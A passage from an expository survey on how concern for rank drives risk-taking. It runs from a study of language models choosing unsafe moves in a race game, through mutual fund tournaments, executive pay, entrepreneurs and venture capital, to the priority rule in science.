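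Position had no consistent effect on how often the models played Unsafe. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe in 33 per cent of decisions when it was last and 20 per cent when it was leading, as the theory predicts. When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, the model played Unsafe more often when leading (63 per cent) than when last (50 per cent). GPT-5.4-nano, without such a description, played Unsafe in 84 to 87 per cent of decisions in every position.

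Pham and colleagues suggest that the reversal may be a selection effect. Unsafe moves are faster, so players who often choose them tend to become leaders. A leader may therefore be playing Unsafe out of habit rather than because it is ahead. The same problem could explain why the simpler regressions on human players had the unexpected sign. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to assign starting positions at random.

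It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail only with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not one of the seven. It correctly answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules, but only 22 per cent of questions about how a move would change the state of the race and 17 per cent of questions about expected payoffs. A model with these gaps could produce a plausible series of moves without weighing the risk of a setback against the prize. Play also depended heavily on the prompt. Changing the executive's described attitude from the most cautious to the most daring raised Unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points in the models tested for this.

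The study's most useful evidence about people comes from its new analysis of the human data. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each Unsafe choice from five facts, including the rival's last move and the gap between the players. The rival's last move accounted for 48 per cent of the weight in the model's predictions, and the gap for only 14 per cent. Even with all five facts, the model's balanced accuracy was 54 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

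## Fund managers and executives ranked on performance

Mutual funds pool savers' money and invest it for a fee, and every year they compete in something close to a tournament. Newspapers and rating firms rank funds of the same type by their returns, and savers send new money to those near the top. A manager therefore has a reason to care about rank even if she doesn't enjoy it. Because fund returns are public, economists can check whether managers who are behind at mid-year take more risk, and they have disagreed about the answer since the 1990s.

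### Why fees reward a gamble

Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024), in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, studied American equity funds from 1999 to 2022. Funds in the top 5 per cent of their category grew by nearly 12 per cent from new money over the following year, and the flow was strongest for the top fifth. Savers are much slower to leave poor funds, according to earlier research that Goriaev, Nijman and Werker (2001) summarise in *On the Empirical Evidence of Mutual Fund Strategic Risk Taking*.

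Fund companies usually charge a fixed percentage of the assets they manage, so these flows determine their income. The table below uses invented but plausible flows for a fund that starts with $1 billion.

| Year-end rank | New money in the following year | Assets afterwards | Fee at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top fifth | +10% | $1.10 billion | $5.5 million |
| Middle three-fifths | 0 | $1.00 billion | $5.0 million |
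| Bottom fifth | −2% | $0.98 billion | $4.9 million |

If the fund is on course to finish in the middle, a bet with equal chances of moving it to the top or bottom fifth raises the average fee from $5.0 million to $5.2 million. A manager with logarithmic utility and no other income would value the bet as much as a certain $5.19 million. She would take it even if she didn't care about rank, because the fee is convex in rank.

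Individual managers often face a similar schedule. In *Compensation Structures in the Mutual Fund Industry*, published in strategy+business, Keith Brown and Laura Starks describe a typical bonus: 100 per cent of salary for finishing in the top quarter of similar funds, 50 per cent for the next quarter and nothing for the bottom half. Suppose the top quarter starts 4 points above the median return, and a manager is 4 points below the median with half the year left. If her return relative to the other funds over that half has a standard deviation of 3 points, her expected bonus is 5 per cent of salary. Doubling the standard deviation raises it to 17 per cent. For a manager 6 points above the median, doubling it would cut the expected bonus from 86 per cent of salary to 74 per cent.

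Economists disagree about how convex the relation between fund flows and performance is. Spiegel and Zhang argued in 2013 that the relation is linear when estimated properly, in which case a fair gamble would not raise the average fee. Lee, Trzcinka and Venkatesan report this result in *Mutual Fund Risk-Shifting and Management Contracts* and find only moderate convexity in their own data.

### Do losing funds take more risk?

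Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, examined 334 growth-oriented funds and treated each year from 1980 to 1991 as a separate tournament. For each fund, they divided the volatility of monthly returns after July by the volatility through July. They then sorted the funds into four groups, according to whether the return through July and this ratio were each above or below the median. If performance had no effect on risk, each group would contain about a quarter of the funds.

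Over the whole period, losing funds were more likely than winning ones to have an above-median change in risk, but in 1980–82 the reverse was true. Goriaev and colleagues report that losing funds with an above-median change rose from 22.4 per cent of all funds in 1980–82 to 31.2 per cent in 1989–91. Since losers are half of all funds, 62 per cent of them had an above-median change in the later years, compared with 38 per cent of winners. Brown and colleagues suggest that competition for rank intensified as the industry grew and investors paid more attention to performance.

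This test compares funds only with one another, so it cannot show whether losers added risk or winners cut it, or by how much.

Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, repeated the test with daily returns for 230 funds from 1985 to 1995. He found the same pattern as Brown and colleagues when he combined the daily returns into monthly ones, but not when he used the daily returns directly. Seven monthly returns are too few to estimate volatility well, whereas the same months contain about 150 daily returns. Volatility estimates from monthly returns are also biased if one day's return tends to resemble the previous day's, because small movements then build up over the month. A change in that tendency during the year can look like a change in risk.

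Goriaev and colleagues found that the statistical test wrongly treats funds as independent, even though they often hold similar stocks. Suppose 28 per cent of 400 funds are both losing and in the higher-risk half. If the funds were independent, a departure this large from 25 per cent would arise by chance less than 2 per cent of the time. If they provide only as much information as 40 independent funds, it would arise about 45 per cent of the time.

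Goriaev and colleagues applied the usual test to data on 811 growth funds and found significant gambling by losers in every year from 1987 to 1991, and significant evidence of the opposite in four other years. After they allowed for correlated returns, only one year out of 19 remained significant at the 5 per cent level, about what chance alone would produce. This means the early studies had much less evidence that losers gamble than they seemed to have, though it doesn't establish that losers never do.

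### How sorting can create a false result

Schwarz (2012), in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, explains why studies had reached different conclusions. Researchers who sort funds by their mid-year returns also partly sort them by the risk the funds took in the first half of the year.

Suppose every fund has a normal volatility of 15 per cent a year. In the first half, half of the funds happen to have a volatility of 18 per cent and the rest 12. The market rises, so the riskier funds earn more and become the mid-year winners. In the second half, all the funds return to 15 per cent. The winners' volatility has fallen by a sixth and the losers' has risen by a quarter, so every loser appears to be gambling to catch up, although no manager has reacted to her rank. If the market had fallen, the riskier funds would have been the losers, and the winners would have appeared to gamble.

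After correcting for this bias, Schwarz still found that losing managers increased risk in the second half, regardless of how the market did in the first. The method, as Lee and colleagues describe it, examines managers' trades instead of their funds' volatility. If a manager wants more risk, the stocks she buys should be riskier than the average stock she already holds. Such purchases are better evidence of intent than a change in volatility, which the market can also cause.

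### When winners change their risk

*Difference in Interim Performance and Risk Taking with Short-Sale Constraints* (Basak and Makarov, 2010) studies many risk-neutral managers who each choose between a stock and a safe bond. The new money a fund receives is a convex function of the difference between its performance and the industry average. Managers therefore want to be as different from the average as possible, and the ones who are losing are not necessarily the ones who should gamble.

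For example, suppose 40 per cent of funds have grown from 100 to 120 by mid-year, and the other 60 per cent have fallen to 90. The stock will rise or fall by 10 per cent with equal probability. If the winners hold the stock and the losers hold the bond, the average fund gains or loses 4.8. A winner gains or loses 12, so her distance from the average changes by 7.2, compared with 4.8 if she held the bond. A loser's distance changes by 4.8 with the bond, but would change by only 4.2 with the stock. Nobody wants to switch, and the winners have the more volatile portfolios.

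The losers in this example are also gambling, because they are betting that the market will fall while nearly half of the industry's money is in stocks. A researcher who looked only at the volatility of their returns would call them cautious, so studies of tournaments should measure how much a fund's return varies relative to the returns of its competitors or its benchmark, the index investors judge it against.

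Basak and Makarov point out that Busse's daily results, which if anything showed winners taking more risk, are consistent with a tournament of this kind. This is a fair defence of the tournament idea, but it makes the idea harder to test, because some version of it now fits whether winners or losers take more risk. The result also depends on managers' attitude to risk, since sufficiently risk-averse managers in their extended model hardly respond to mid-year performance.

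Chen and colleagues reach a different conclusion by considering how many rivals the leader has. A leader with one rival always does better by cutting her risk, but when she has many, one of them will probably get lucky, and a small lead offers little protection. The next table shows the leader's chance of winning a single prize when her rivals are level with one another and all take full risk. Her lead is in standard deviations of a rival's second-half return.

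| Rivals | Lead | Chance if she cuts risk to zero | Chance if she takes full risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 69% | 64% |
| 9 | 0.5 | 4% | 20% |
| 9 | 2 | 81% | 67% |

In this model, everyone takes full risk at the start of the year, because whoever leads at mid-year can then protect her lead. Those behind at mid-year cannot increase their risk, since it is already at the maximum, so only the leader changes her behaviour, and only if she is far enough ahead. Everyone prefers betting on individual stocks to betting on the whole market, because a leader could copy a market bet and keep her lead.

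Chen and colleagues tested this using daily returns for 58,419 fund-years across 12 fund categories. They compared each fund's annualised volatility before and after the end of June. Funds in the top fifth reduced their volatility by 0.42 percentage points more than funds in the middle. This is small beside an average volatility of 20 per cent, but the cut varied widely within the top fifth. Funds in the top 5 per cent cut volatility by 1.9 points relative to the middle, while those between the 80th and 90th percentiles did not cut it. Each extra percentage point of lead was associated with a further cut of 0.63 points.

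Funds in the bottom fifth also reduced their volatility, by 0.34 points more than funds in the middle. The model does not predict this, and Chen and colleagues suggest that managers may fear dismissal. Another possible explanation is mean reversion. Funds at either extreme probably got there by taking more risk than usual, so their risk would tend to fall afterwards whether or not their managers cared about the prize.

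The timing is better evidence that leaders deliberately protect their position. When Chen and colleagues measured volatility in December alone, leaders had cut it by 0.82 points, about twice the July-to-December figure, while the cut among losers was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Reversion alone doesn't obviously explain why the two groups would diverge near the end of the year. On this evidence, big leaders become more cautious, but the claim that losers become bolder depends much more on how researchers measure risk.

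### Bonuses and benchmarks

A fund company's fee rises with its assets, but its managers may be paid on a different basis. Lee and colleagues cite research by Ma, Tang and Gómez, which found that more than 98 per cent of American managers had variable pay, and that for more than 79 per cent it depended on the fund's performance against a benchmark. Bonuses could reach three times base salary, and managers earned more for beating the benchmark without losing anything for falling short.

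Under such a contract, extra risk is worth most to a manager whose fund is level with the benchmark. If her bonus is proportional to any return above the benchmark, raising the standard deviation of her relative return from 3 percentage points to 4 adds 0.40 points to the average return on which she earns a bonus. If she were 5 points ahead or behind, the same increase would add only 0.14. In a contest for flows, by contrast, managers well behind should have much more reason to gamble than those well ahead.

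Lee and colleagues examined 3,265 funds from 2000 to 2013 and measured changes in tracking error, the volatility of the gap between a fund's return and its benchmark's. Tracking error rose most in funds that were close to their benchmark at mid-year. The exception was a few funds with extremely poor returns, whose managers may have been gambling to save their jobs.

For 2005 to 2010, Lee and colleagues also read the funds' disclosures about pay. In about 24 per cent of cases, the manager's pay did not depend on performance, and in this group they found no significant relation between risk and distance from the benchmark. The difference between funds with and without performance pay remained when they matched the funds by year, style, size, age, fees, past returns and other characteristics, and also when they controlled for first-half volatility. The pattern disappeared when they assigned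 each fund a benchmark at random.

Their measure of the incentive from flows was not significant once they included distance from the benchmark. Contracts therefore explain this pattern better than competition for new money does. However, matching cannot rule out unobserved differences between the two groups of funds, and the pattern is slight. For the typical fund, the main estimate implies that a distance of 5.6 points from the benchmark (one standard deviation) lowers the ratio of second-half to first-half tracking error, which is usually close to 1, by only about 0.003.

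Managers who owned more of their own fund shifted risk less. Concave utility would produce this result, because these managers would lose more of their own wealth if a bet failed.

### What investors lose

Huang, Sialm and Zhang (2009), in *Risk Shifting and Mutual Fund Performance*, measured how changes in funds' risk affected savers in 2,335 American equity funds between 1980 and 2006. They compared each fund's actual volatility over the previous three years with the volatility its latest holdings would have had over the same period. Because both figures cover the same market conditions, the difference reflects changes in the fund's holdings.

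Funds whose volatility rose by more than 2.5 points on this measure later earned 2.6 per cent a year less than their exposure to common market risks would predict. The shortfall came mainly from bets on particular companies or industries. It appeared mostly in funds that traded little, so trading costs do not explain it.

Lee and colleagues estimate the total cost to investors at about $26 billion a year. They multiplied the assets of the fifth of funds with the largest increases in tracking error by an underperformance of roughly 5 per cent a year, a figure from a later version of Huang and colleagues' work. The estimate is too broad to measure the cost of competing for rank, or even of bonus contracts, because it includes funds that increased risk for any reason. Unskilled managers may also both take more risk and choose worse stocks.

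### Executives competing for the top job

Senior managers also compete for the chief executive's job, which only one of them can get. The losers usually keep their current jobs and salaries, so a risky project that might make a manager stand out can be attractive even if it is a poor bet for shareholders.

Kini and Williams (2012), in *Tournament incentives, firm risk, and corporate policies*, measured the tournament prize as the gap between the chief executive's pay and that of the next layer of managers. Firms with larger gaps were riskier. They spent more on research and development, concentrated on fewer lines of business, borrowed more, and spent less on capital investment such as buildings and equipment. Managers who want a chance of exceptional results might well make these choices.

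But boards do not set pay gaps at random. A company in a risky industry may offer its chief executive more because the job is harder or because it needs an unusually talented person. The pay gap and the firm's risk would then rise together even if nobody took a risk to win promotion.

Coles, Li and Wang extended the idea to competition between chief executives of different companies. The prize is the gap between a chief executive's pay and that of one of the best-paid chief executives in the industry. A chief executive may win it without changing companies, since the board may raise his pay to keep him. A firm has less control over its rivals' pay than over its own, which reduces the problem of reverse causation but does not remove it, because a promising new technology could raise both pay and risk across an industry.

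*Industry tournament incentives and corporate innovation* reports that larger outside pay gaps are associated with more innovation, more valuable innovation and more firm-specific risk. To get closer to cause and effect, the paper uses a quasi-natural experiment, in which an external event changes the incentive for some firms but not others. It also uses an instrumental variable, which affects the outcome only by changing the pay gap.

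Good examples are hard to find, but American courts may offer one. In some states, they let a firm stop an executive from joining a rival if he would inevitably reveal its secrets. Adopting this rule makes the outside prize harder to win, but it also protects the firm's research from competitors, which could affect innovation directly.

Executives' bets can also harm people outside the firm. *Industry Tournament Incentives and the U.S. Financial Systemic Risk* covers American financial firms from 1992 to 2021. It finds that trouble at a firm was more strongly associated with severe losses across the financial system when the firm's chief executive had more to gain from the outside gap. An executive who wants to stand out has little reason to make the same bet as everyone else, but he may still borrow heavily from other institutions, which would then share his losses. The association alone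 does not show whether executives understood or accepted that danger.

### Pay or prestige

Becoming chief executive brings money, power and prestige at once. Studies of pay gaps measure only the money, so they cannot show whether executives would take the same risks for a more prestigious title at the same salary. A test would need to vary a position's prestige without changing its pay or the holder's later earnings.

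Public league tables for funds come closer to this, but they have the same difficulty. Lee and colleagues mention a finding by Kaniel and Parham that funds just outside the *Wall Street Journal*'s "Category Kings" list increased their tracking error, apparently to get onto it. A manager may enjoy seeing her fund in the newspaper, but according to Chen and colleagues, the funds that receive this attention also attract much more money.

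Kempf and Ruenzi, in *Tournaments in Mutual Fund Families*, found that managers who work for the same company adjust their risk according to their position among its funds. People may care a great deal about their rank among colleagues, so a taste for rank is a plausible explanation. But colleagues also compete for promotion, which could explain the same behavior.

The closest to a direct comparison comes from the managers without performance pay in Lee and colleagues' study. They still appeared in published rankings, so a strong taste for rank should have affected their choices, yet the risk they took was not significantly related to their mid-year performance against the benchmark. This fits the earlier experiment in which professionals on a flat fee responded little to rank when they invested for clients. The comparison is imperfect because beating an index is different from outranking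 other managers. The estimate for this group was also about half the size of the estimate for all funds, so a weak effect is still possible.

Nearly all the evidence from funds and companies therefore concerns rewards for rank, and the evidence on benchmark bonuses concerns rewards for beating a fixed benchmark. A taste for rank could add to these incentives, but none of the studies separates its effect from theirs. Kirchler and colleagues' experiments, in which some league tables did not affect pay, are better evidence that finance professionals care about rank itself.

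## Entrepreneurs, venture investors and the appeal of rare large wins

Someone who starts a company usually risks her own savings and several years of pay, whereas a fund manager who bets to climb the rankings mostly risks other people's money. The founder's bet will probably disappoint her but might make her very rich. Such bets have positive skewness, and a preference for them is different from a preference for risk.

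### Skewness and variance

Here are three fair gambles for the square-root agent from earlier, who owns 100.

| Gamble | Possible results | What she would pay to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 10% chance of winning 90, 90% chance of losing 10 | 1.7 |
| Coin toss | 50% chance of winning 30, 50% chance of losing 30 | 2.3 |
| Reverse long shot | 90% chance of winning 10, 10% chance of losing 90 | 4.8 |

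Each gamble has an average gain of zero and a variance (the average squared distance from that mean) of 900. Someone who cared only about the mean and the variance would like them all equally, but someone who prefers positive skewness likes the long shot best and the reverse long shot least.

The square-root agent has this preference, although she refuses all three gambles. For a small fair gamble x, expected utility is approximately

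u(w) + ½u″E[x²] + ⅙u‴E[x³].

The variance E[x²] lowers the gamble's expected utility because u″ is negative. The last term raises it for positively skewed gambles if u‴ is positive, as it is for the square root and the logarithm. Risk-averse people can therefore dislike a lottery ticket less than other bets with the same variance, but they need some other reason to buy one at a fair price.

### When a long shot raises expected rank

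A taste for rank can be that something. Suppose a fair gamble wins G or loses L. It raises expected rank if

[F(w + G) − F(w)]/G > [F(w) − F(w − L)]/L,

where F is again the share of people who own less than a given amount. The left side measures how crowded the distribution is over the stretch that a win would cross, and the right side does the same for a loss. A long shot therefore appeals when there are many people to pass above the gambler and few just below her.

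Suppose 40 of the agent's 100 neighbours own less than she does. Three of them own between 90 and 100, and none owns less than 10. Of the 60 richer neighbours, two own less than 110 and the rest own between 110 and 190. The long shot gives her a 10 per cent chance of passing 60 people and a 90 per cent chance of dropping three places, so she gains 3.3 places on average. With the reverse long shot, she would lose 2.2 places on average. With the additive taste for rank from Robson's model, she accepts the long shot if k, the value of going from the bottom rank to the top, is above about 2.5. At that threshold, going from bottom to top is worth as much to her as a rise in wealth from 100 to 157.

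Suppose 30 of the richer neighbours, instead of two, own less than 110. The long shot still gains her 3.3 places, but the reverse long shot gains her 23. If k is 2, she would refuse the first and accept the second, which is the bet most likely to ruin her.

A bigger jackpot wouldn't improve her expected rank either. A 1 per cent chance of winning 990, with a loss of 10 otherwise, would take her past the same 60 people a tenth as often, and she would lose 2.4 places on average. If she values each step in rank equally, she wants a win just large enough to pass those 60 people. A billion-dollar long shot would attract her only if she cared most about the highest steps or compared herself with people who are already extremely rich.

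Overweighting small probabilities has the same effect whatever the agent's neighbours own. If she treats every 10 per cent chance as 15 per cent, she expects the long shot to gain 5 on average and the reverse long shot to lose 5. She accepts the first gamble even with square-root utility. A researcher could therefore distinguish overweighting from concern for rank by changing the neighbours' wealth and keeping the gamble the same. The choices of the leading students in *Rank Matters* favour rank over overweighting as an explanation.

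### What entrepreneurs earn

Starting a company is like betting on a long shot in that large wins are rare. In *Seeking the Roots of Entrepreneurship*, Åstebro, Herz and colleagues (2014) report on 510,654 American firms founded in 1996. Six years later, more than half had failed, fewer than 10 per cent had annual sales above $1 million, and only 175 had sales above $100 million.

The typical founder does not seem to earn a premium for taking this risk. Hamilton (2000), in *Does entrepreneurship pay?*, estimated that people who had been in business for ten years had median earnings 35 per cent lower than in paid work. He found that low ability among those who left paid work could not explain the gap. The difference in mean earnings is less clear because a few very successful owners pull up the mean.

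Owners also have capital at stake. In *The Returns to Entrepreneurial Investment*, Moskowitz and Vissing-Jorgensen (2002) studied American private equity, meaning ownership of companies whose shares do not trade on a stock market. Households that owned such companies kept on average more than 70 per cent of their private equity in a single firm they helped run. Only about a third of new firms survived for ten years. An owner might reasonably want about 10 percentage points a year more than the stock market pays to take on this risk, yet between 1989 and 1998 private equity as a whole returned no more than public shares.

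Average returns are also higher than most owners' returns. In one of Moskowitz and Vissing-Jorgensen's illustrations, an index of all private firms grows by 10.9 per cent a year while the average firm's compound return is 4.7 per cent. The rare firms that become huge raise the index, but an owner with only one firm probably doesn't own one of them.

Later data have made the puzzle smaller. Kartashova (2011), in *The Private Equity Premium Puzzle Revisited*, reproduced the original result with the same method and then added surveys up to 2007. Public shares had done extraordinarily well in the 1990s, but their average return fell to almost nothing between 1999 and 2001, while returns on private equity changed little. Over the whole period from 1989 to 2007, private equity did better. The published version, *Private Equity Premium Puzzle Revisited* (2014), found that the two returns were much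 closer again in 2008–2010. Fleckenstein and Longstaff, in *Private Equity Returns*, used the prices of securities backed by business credit card debt to estimate an expected return on private equity of around 14 per cent a year.

So whether entrepreneurs as a group earn more than shareholders depends heavily on the decade. A moderate premium on the index would not show whether an owner with one company earns enough to compensate for her risk.

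### Other reasons to start a company

The option to quit makes starting a business look more sensible. Suppose a founder can earn 100 a year for ten years in her current job. Her business would pay 180 a year with a probability of one in five and 60 otherwise, an average of 84. But she finds out which after a year and can then return to her job. Over the decade, she has a one-in-five chance of earning 1,800 and otherwise earns 960. With logarithmic utility, that gamble is worth as much to her as a certain 1,089, which is more than the 1,000 she would earn by staying in her job. She would therefore start the business even with an ordinary dislike of risk and no interest in rank.

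Dillon and Stanton (2017), in *Self-Employment Dynamics and the Returns to Entrepreneurship*, found that people often move between paid work and self-employment, a pattern consistent with experimentation. They estimated that the option to return to paid work is valuable enough to reverse the expected earnings penalty of self-employment for the median man. This option explains less about Hamilton's owners, who had had ten years to quit and were still in business.

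Overconfidence could explain why people start ventures and why some of them persist. In a survey of about 3,000 entrepreneurs that Åstebro and colleagues cite, a third put their own chance of success at ten out of ten, though they gave similar businesses much lower odds. Another study followed 820 Canadian inventors who had paid for expert advice. Of those the experts advised to stop, about half kept spending time on their projects and almost a third kept spending money, and they gained little or nothing from it. Inventors who were more optimistic in general were more likely to persist, but those who overestimated their own knowledge were not.

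Optimism may even account for the apparent preference for long shots. Åstebro, Mata and Santos-Pinto gave students and experienced executives lotteries with known odds, so overconfidence in their own skill could not affect their choices. They concluded that optimism rather than convex utility explained why people chose skewed lotteries. Concern for rank works through convex reduced-form utility, so the finding is evidence against that explanation. The evidence is weak, however, because a laboratory prize is usually too small to change anyone's standing among friends or rivals.

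Many owners like being their own boss. In laboratory experiments that Åstebro and colleagues review, people gave up 8 to 15 per cent of their expected earnings to keep control of their payoff. But independence doesn't require a risky bet on a large win. Most small firms belong to lawyers, restaurateurs, craftsmen and the like, who neither expect nor want them to grow much. The wish for independence therefore explains better why someone opens a restaurant than why she tries to build the next giant software company. Independence and other private benefits would also have to be worth 143 per cent of annual household income to make up a 10-point shortfall in returns for the median entrepreneur, according to a calculation by Moskowitz and Vissing-Jorgensen that weighted households by the size of their holdings.

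Hamilton's earnings gap is hard for the additive version of concern for rank to explain. In a population whose 84th percentile earns 1.65 times the median, a median earner whose pay falls by 35 per cent drops in rank from 0.50 to about 0.19. Even if success would take her to the top, she needs a 38 per cent chance of it to keep her expected rank from falling. Most founders' chances of great wealth are far lower. Concern for rank can still make such a bet attractive if gains in rank near the top matter far more than gains elsewhere, if failure is brief, or if she compares herself only with other founders, but each of these is an extra assumption.

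The most favourable evidence comes from China, where Holm, Opper and Nee compared 700 entrepreneurs with 200 other people. The two groups made similar choices between safe and risky payments. Entrepreneurs were more willing to enter a competition that depended on their own skill, though on average they did not overestimate how well they would do. Åstebro and colleagues note that entrepreneurs may like competition itself. That is close to a taste for rank, but people can enjoy a contest without caring much where they finish.

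Åstebro and colleagues conclude that there is no conclusive evidence for any single explanation, but rank was not one of the three they examined in detail. They suggest that different motives may matter for different kinds of business, which seems more likely than barbers and biotechnology founders sharing the same motive.

### Roussanov's model of status and concentrated wealth

Roussanov (2010), in *Diversification and Its Discontents*, gives status a different part in the explanation. He asks why rich households keep so much of their wealth in one private company, when they could spread it over the stock market. His one-period utility function is

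U = W^(1−γ)/(1−γ) + ηm^(1−γ)(W/m),

where W is a household's wealth and m is average wealth. The first term is ordinary concave utility, which flattens faster when γ is larger. The second is status, and η is its weight. The factor m^(1−γ) keeps the two terms in balance as the whole economy grows.

Status here means wealth relative to the average, so Roussanov's investors care about distance and not about rank. Utility remains concave in W, and they refuse every fair gamble. What changes is which risks they mind most. The marginal utility of wealth is

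W^(−γ) + ηm^(−γ),

which falls when everyone else gets richer. With γ equal to 2 and η equal to 1, an extra unit of wealth adds 0.69 to the status term in a boom that lifts average wealth to 1.2, and 1.56 in a slump that cuts it to 0.8. The stock market pays well in booms, when a gain buys little status. A private company may do well when other people are doing badly, and its owner then moves far ahead of them. She therefore puts more into her own company, and less into the market, than someone who ignores status.

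This would not follow if people cared more about keeping up with others than about getting ahead of them. They would then want money most in a boom and buy what everybody else owned. Roussanov concedes that neither assumption is obviously right, but assumes that getting ahead matters more because surveys suggest that richer people care more about their relative position.

Status also makes rich people less cautious about their own wealth. Relative risk aversion in the model is

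γ/(1 + η(W/m)^γ).

With Roussanov's main values, γ = 14 and η = 1, relative risk aversion is 14 for someone with half the average wealth, 7 at the average and 1 for someone a fifth above it. As wealth rises, the preference for positive skewness falls at the same rate as risk aversion. Rich owners in the model hold private companies because they tolerate risks that others do not share, and they care less than anyone about the chance of a jackpot. Poor people value that chance most, but they can get it more cheaply from a lottery ticket than from a company.

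To test the model, Roussanov gave the private asset the same expected return as the stock market and three times its volatility. He chose γ and η so that average holdings came close to those of American households, then checked how holdings varied with wealth. Among stockholders in the richest 1 per cent, risky assets made up 63 per cent of wealth in the data and 98 per cent in the model. Undiversified holdings made up 77 per cent of their equity in the data and 83 per cent in the model. The model's figures are too high, but a standard model without status predicts the same portfolio for everyone and fits the richest households much less well.

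Wealth mobility provides a better test because Roussanov did not fit the model to it. Over ten years, about a third of the richest 1 per cent fell out of that group. The model with status predicts that a quarter would drop out, compared with 5 per cent in the standard model.

Roussanov's model does not explain why poorer people own businesses. A founder usually has to put a large part of her wealth into her firm. When Roussanov required founders to invest at least 20 per cent of their wealth, only the very rich chose to start a firm. But in the data, 8 per cent of stockholding households in the poorer half had a concentrated holding, which took up about 20 per cent of their assets on average. His assumption about returns also came from Moskowitz and Vissing-Jorgensen. If private companies earn higher returns than public ones, as Kartashova found for most of the later period, there is less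 for status to explain.

Roussanov and Savor, in *Status, Marriage, and Managers' Attitudes to Risk*, looked for the effect among chief executives. If men and women compete on wealth to attract a spouse, single people should take more risk. Firms with single chief executives did have more volatile share prices and invested more aggressively, though the difference was smaller for older executives. The difference persisted when they used variation in divorce law to isolate the effect of marriage. This is evidence that people value rank for the rewards it brings, as in Cole and colleagues' model, since there is no obvious reason why a taste for rank itself would weaken after marriage.

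### Venture investors

Venture capital funds use outside investors' money to buy stakes in young companies that might grow very fast. Åstebro and colleagues report the results of Hall and Woodward's study of 22,000 American start-ups with venture backing. The founders' shares ended up worthless in almost three-quarters of the companies, but their average value was $5.8 million.

The average payoff of $5.8 million from starting a company can be simplified to a one-in-four chance of $23.2 million. A founder with $200,000 of savings and logarithmic utility would value that chance at only about $460,000. If she had to give up $100,000 a year in salary for five years, or $500,000 in total, she would do better to keep her job. Hall and Woodward reached the same conclusion for people with normal risk aversion.

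Her investors can spread their bets, so they have much less reason to be put off. They can lose no more than their stake in each company, while the possible gain has no fixed limit. A $100 million fund might divide its money equally among 20 companies. If thirteen return nothing, five return their original $5 million each, one returns $25 million and one returns $200 million, the fund collects $250 million, 80 per cent of it from one company. Without that company, investors would have lost half their money. A venture investor in this position has good reason to care more about how large a company could become than about whether it will probably fail.

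The manager's pay adds to the appeal of rare large wins. Venture managers typically receive carried interest, a share of the fund's profits that is often 20 per cent, but do not pay a share of its losses. The next table applies this arrangement to the three gambles from the start of the section, for a fund of $100 million. In the last column, the manager receives 20 per cent of only the gains above a threshold.

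| Gamble | Average carried interest | With a threshold of 8% | With a threshold of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | $1.8 million | $1.64 million | $0.8 million |
| Coin toss | $3.0 million | $2.2 million | 0 |
| Reverse long shot | $1.8 million | $0.36 million | 0 |

Carried interest without a threshold rewards risk, but it does not favour a bet that will probably lose a little and might win a lot over one that will probably win a little and might lose a lot. A high threshold favours the first kind, the long shot. The contract need not set this threshold, because a manager who can raise her next fund only after an outstanding result already faces one. A stake in a start-up can lose at most 100 per cent of its value but can gain thousands of per cent, so the riskiest start-ups on offer also tend to have the most positive skewness.

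Limited liability also protects the fund if a company fails with unpaid debts or harms its customers. Ordinary business owners often have less protection. Moskowitz and Vissing-Jorgensen point out that many pledge personal property, typically their homes, against the firm's debts, so they can lose more than they invested.

All of these incentives would lead even an investor with no interest in rank to back long shots. League tables could strengthen the incentives, as they do for mutual funds, if outside investors put their money with the top-ranked managers. But Hall and Woodward's data record what start-ups paid out, and cannot show how much of the appetite for long shots came from reputation and how much from carried interest.

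A concern for rank does not necessarily produce a fear of missing out. Suppose nine of ten otherwise equal funds buy into a start-up that has a 1 per cent chance of enormous success and will otherwise fail. If the tenth fund stays out, it has a 99 per cent chance of finishing first, because the others lose their stakes if the start-up fails. If it joins them, all ten tie. A manager who cared only about rank, and valued each step up the ranking equally, would stay out. She has reason to fear missing out only if missing the one great success would hurt her more than avoiding 99 failures would help her, as it might if clients remember who backed the winner but forget who avoided the failures.

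## Credit for being first in science

Scientists want colleagues to remember them for finding something first, much as venture funds want clients to remember them for backing the winner. Under the priority rule, whoever publishes a discovery first gets the credit, and a second team that makes it independently gets little.

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz quarrelled over which of them had invented calculus, and Charles Darwin was distraught to receive a manuscript from Alfred Wallace that closely resembled his own unpublished theory. In 1957 the sociologist Robert Merton traced such disputes to how science rewards people. A scientist who publishes a result lets everyone use it and keeps only the recognition for having found it. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) quotes Merton as saying that property rights in science are "whittled down to just this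 one".

The economic case for the rule is that basic research rarely produces anything to sell, so researchers need some other reward. Credit serves as one, and because they receive it only when they publish, it also encourages them to share what they know. According to Hill and Stein, *Toward a new economics of science* (Dasgupta and David, 1994) gives another reason why the second team gets so little credit. Once the first paper is out, the second team cannot prove that it would have succeeded without reading it.

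Credit also brings grants, promotion and prizes, so even a scientist who takes no pleasure in beating others benefits from ranking first. The models below assume that scientists want credit, without explaining why.

### When only the best result counts

Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, asked whether competition for such a reward leads teams to choose the right projects. In their model, two teams each pick a project from a publicly known set, without seeing the other's choice. Each project produces a result of uncertain quality x. Society uses only the better result, so the research is worth max(x₁, x₂). The team with the better result receives that whole value, and the other team gets nothing. Neither team likes or dislikes risk in itself.

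Suppose a cautious project is equally likely to give any result between 4 and 5, and a bold one any result between 3 and 6. Both average 4.5. If one team switches to the bold project while its rival stays cautious, it still wins half the time, but with better results on average. Its average reward rises by 0.28, while society gains only 0.22. The rival loses the other 0.06 because it can no longer count on winning when its own result is very good.

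Now suppose the bold project costs an extra 0.2.

| Projects chosen | Average reward after the extra cost | Value to society after the extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Both cautious | 2.33 each | 4.67 |
| One bold, one cautious | 2.41 for the bold team, 2.28 for the other | 4.69 |
| Both bold | 2.30 each | 4.60 |

Each team does better with the bold project whatever its rival does, so both choose it and end up worse off than if both had been cautious. Society would be best off with one team on the bold project and the other on the cautious one.

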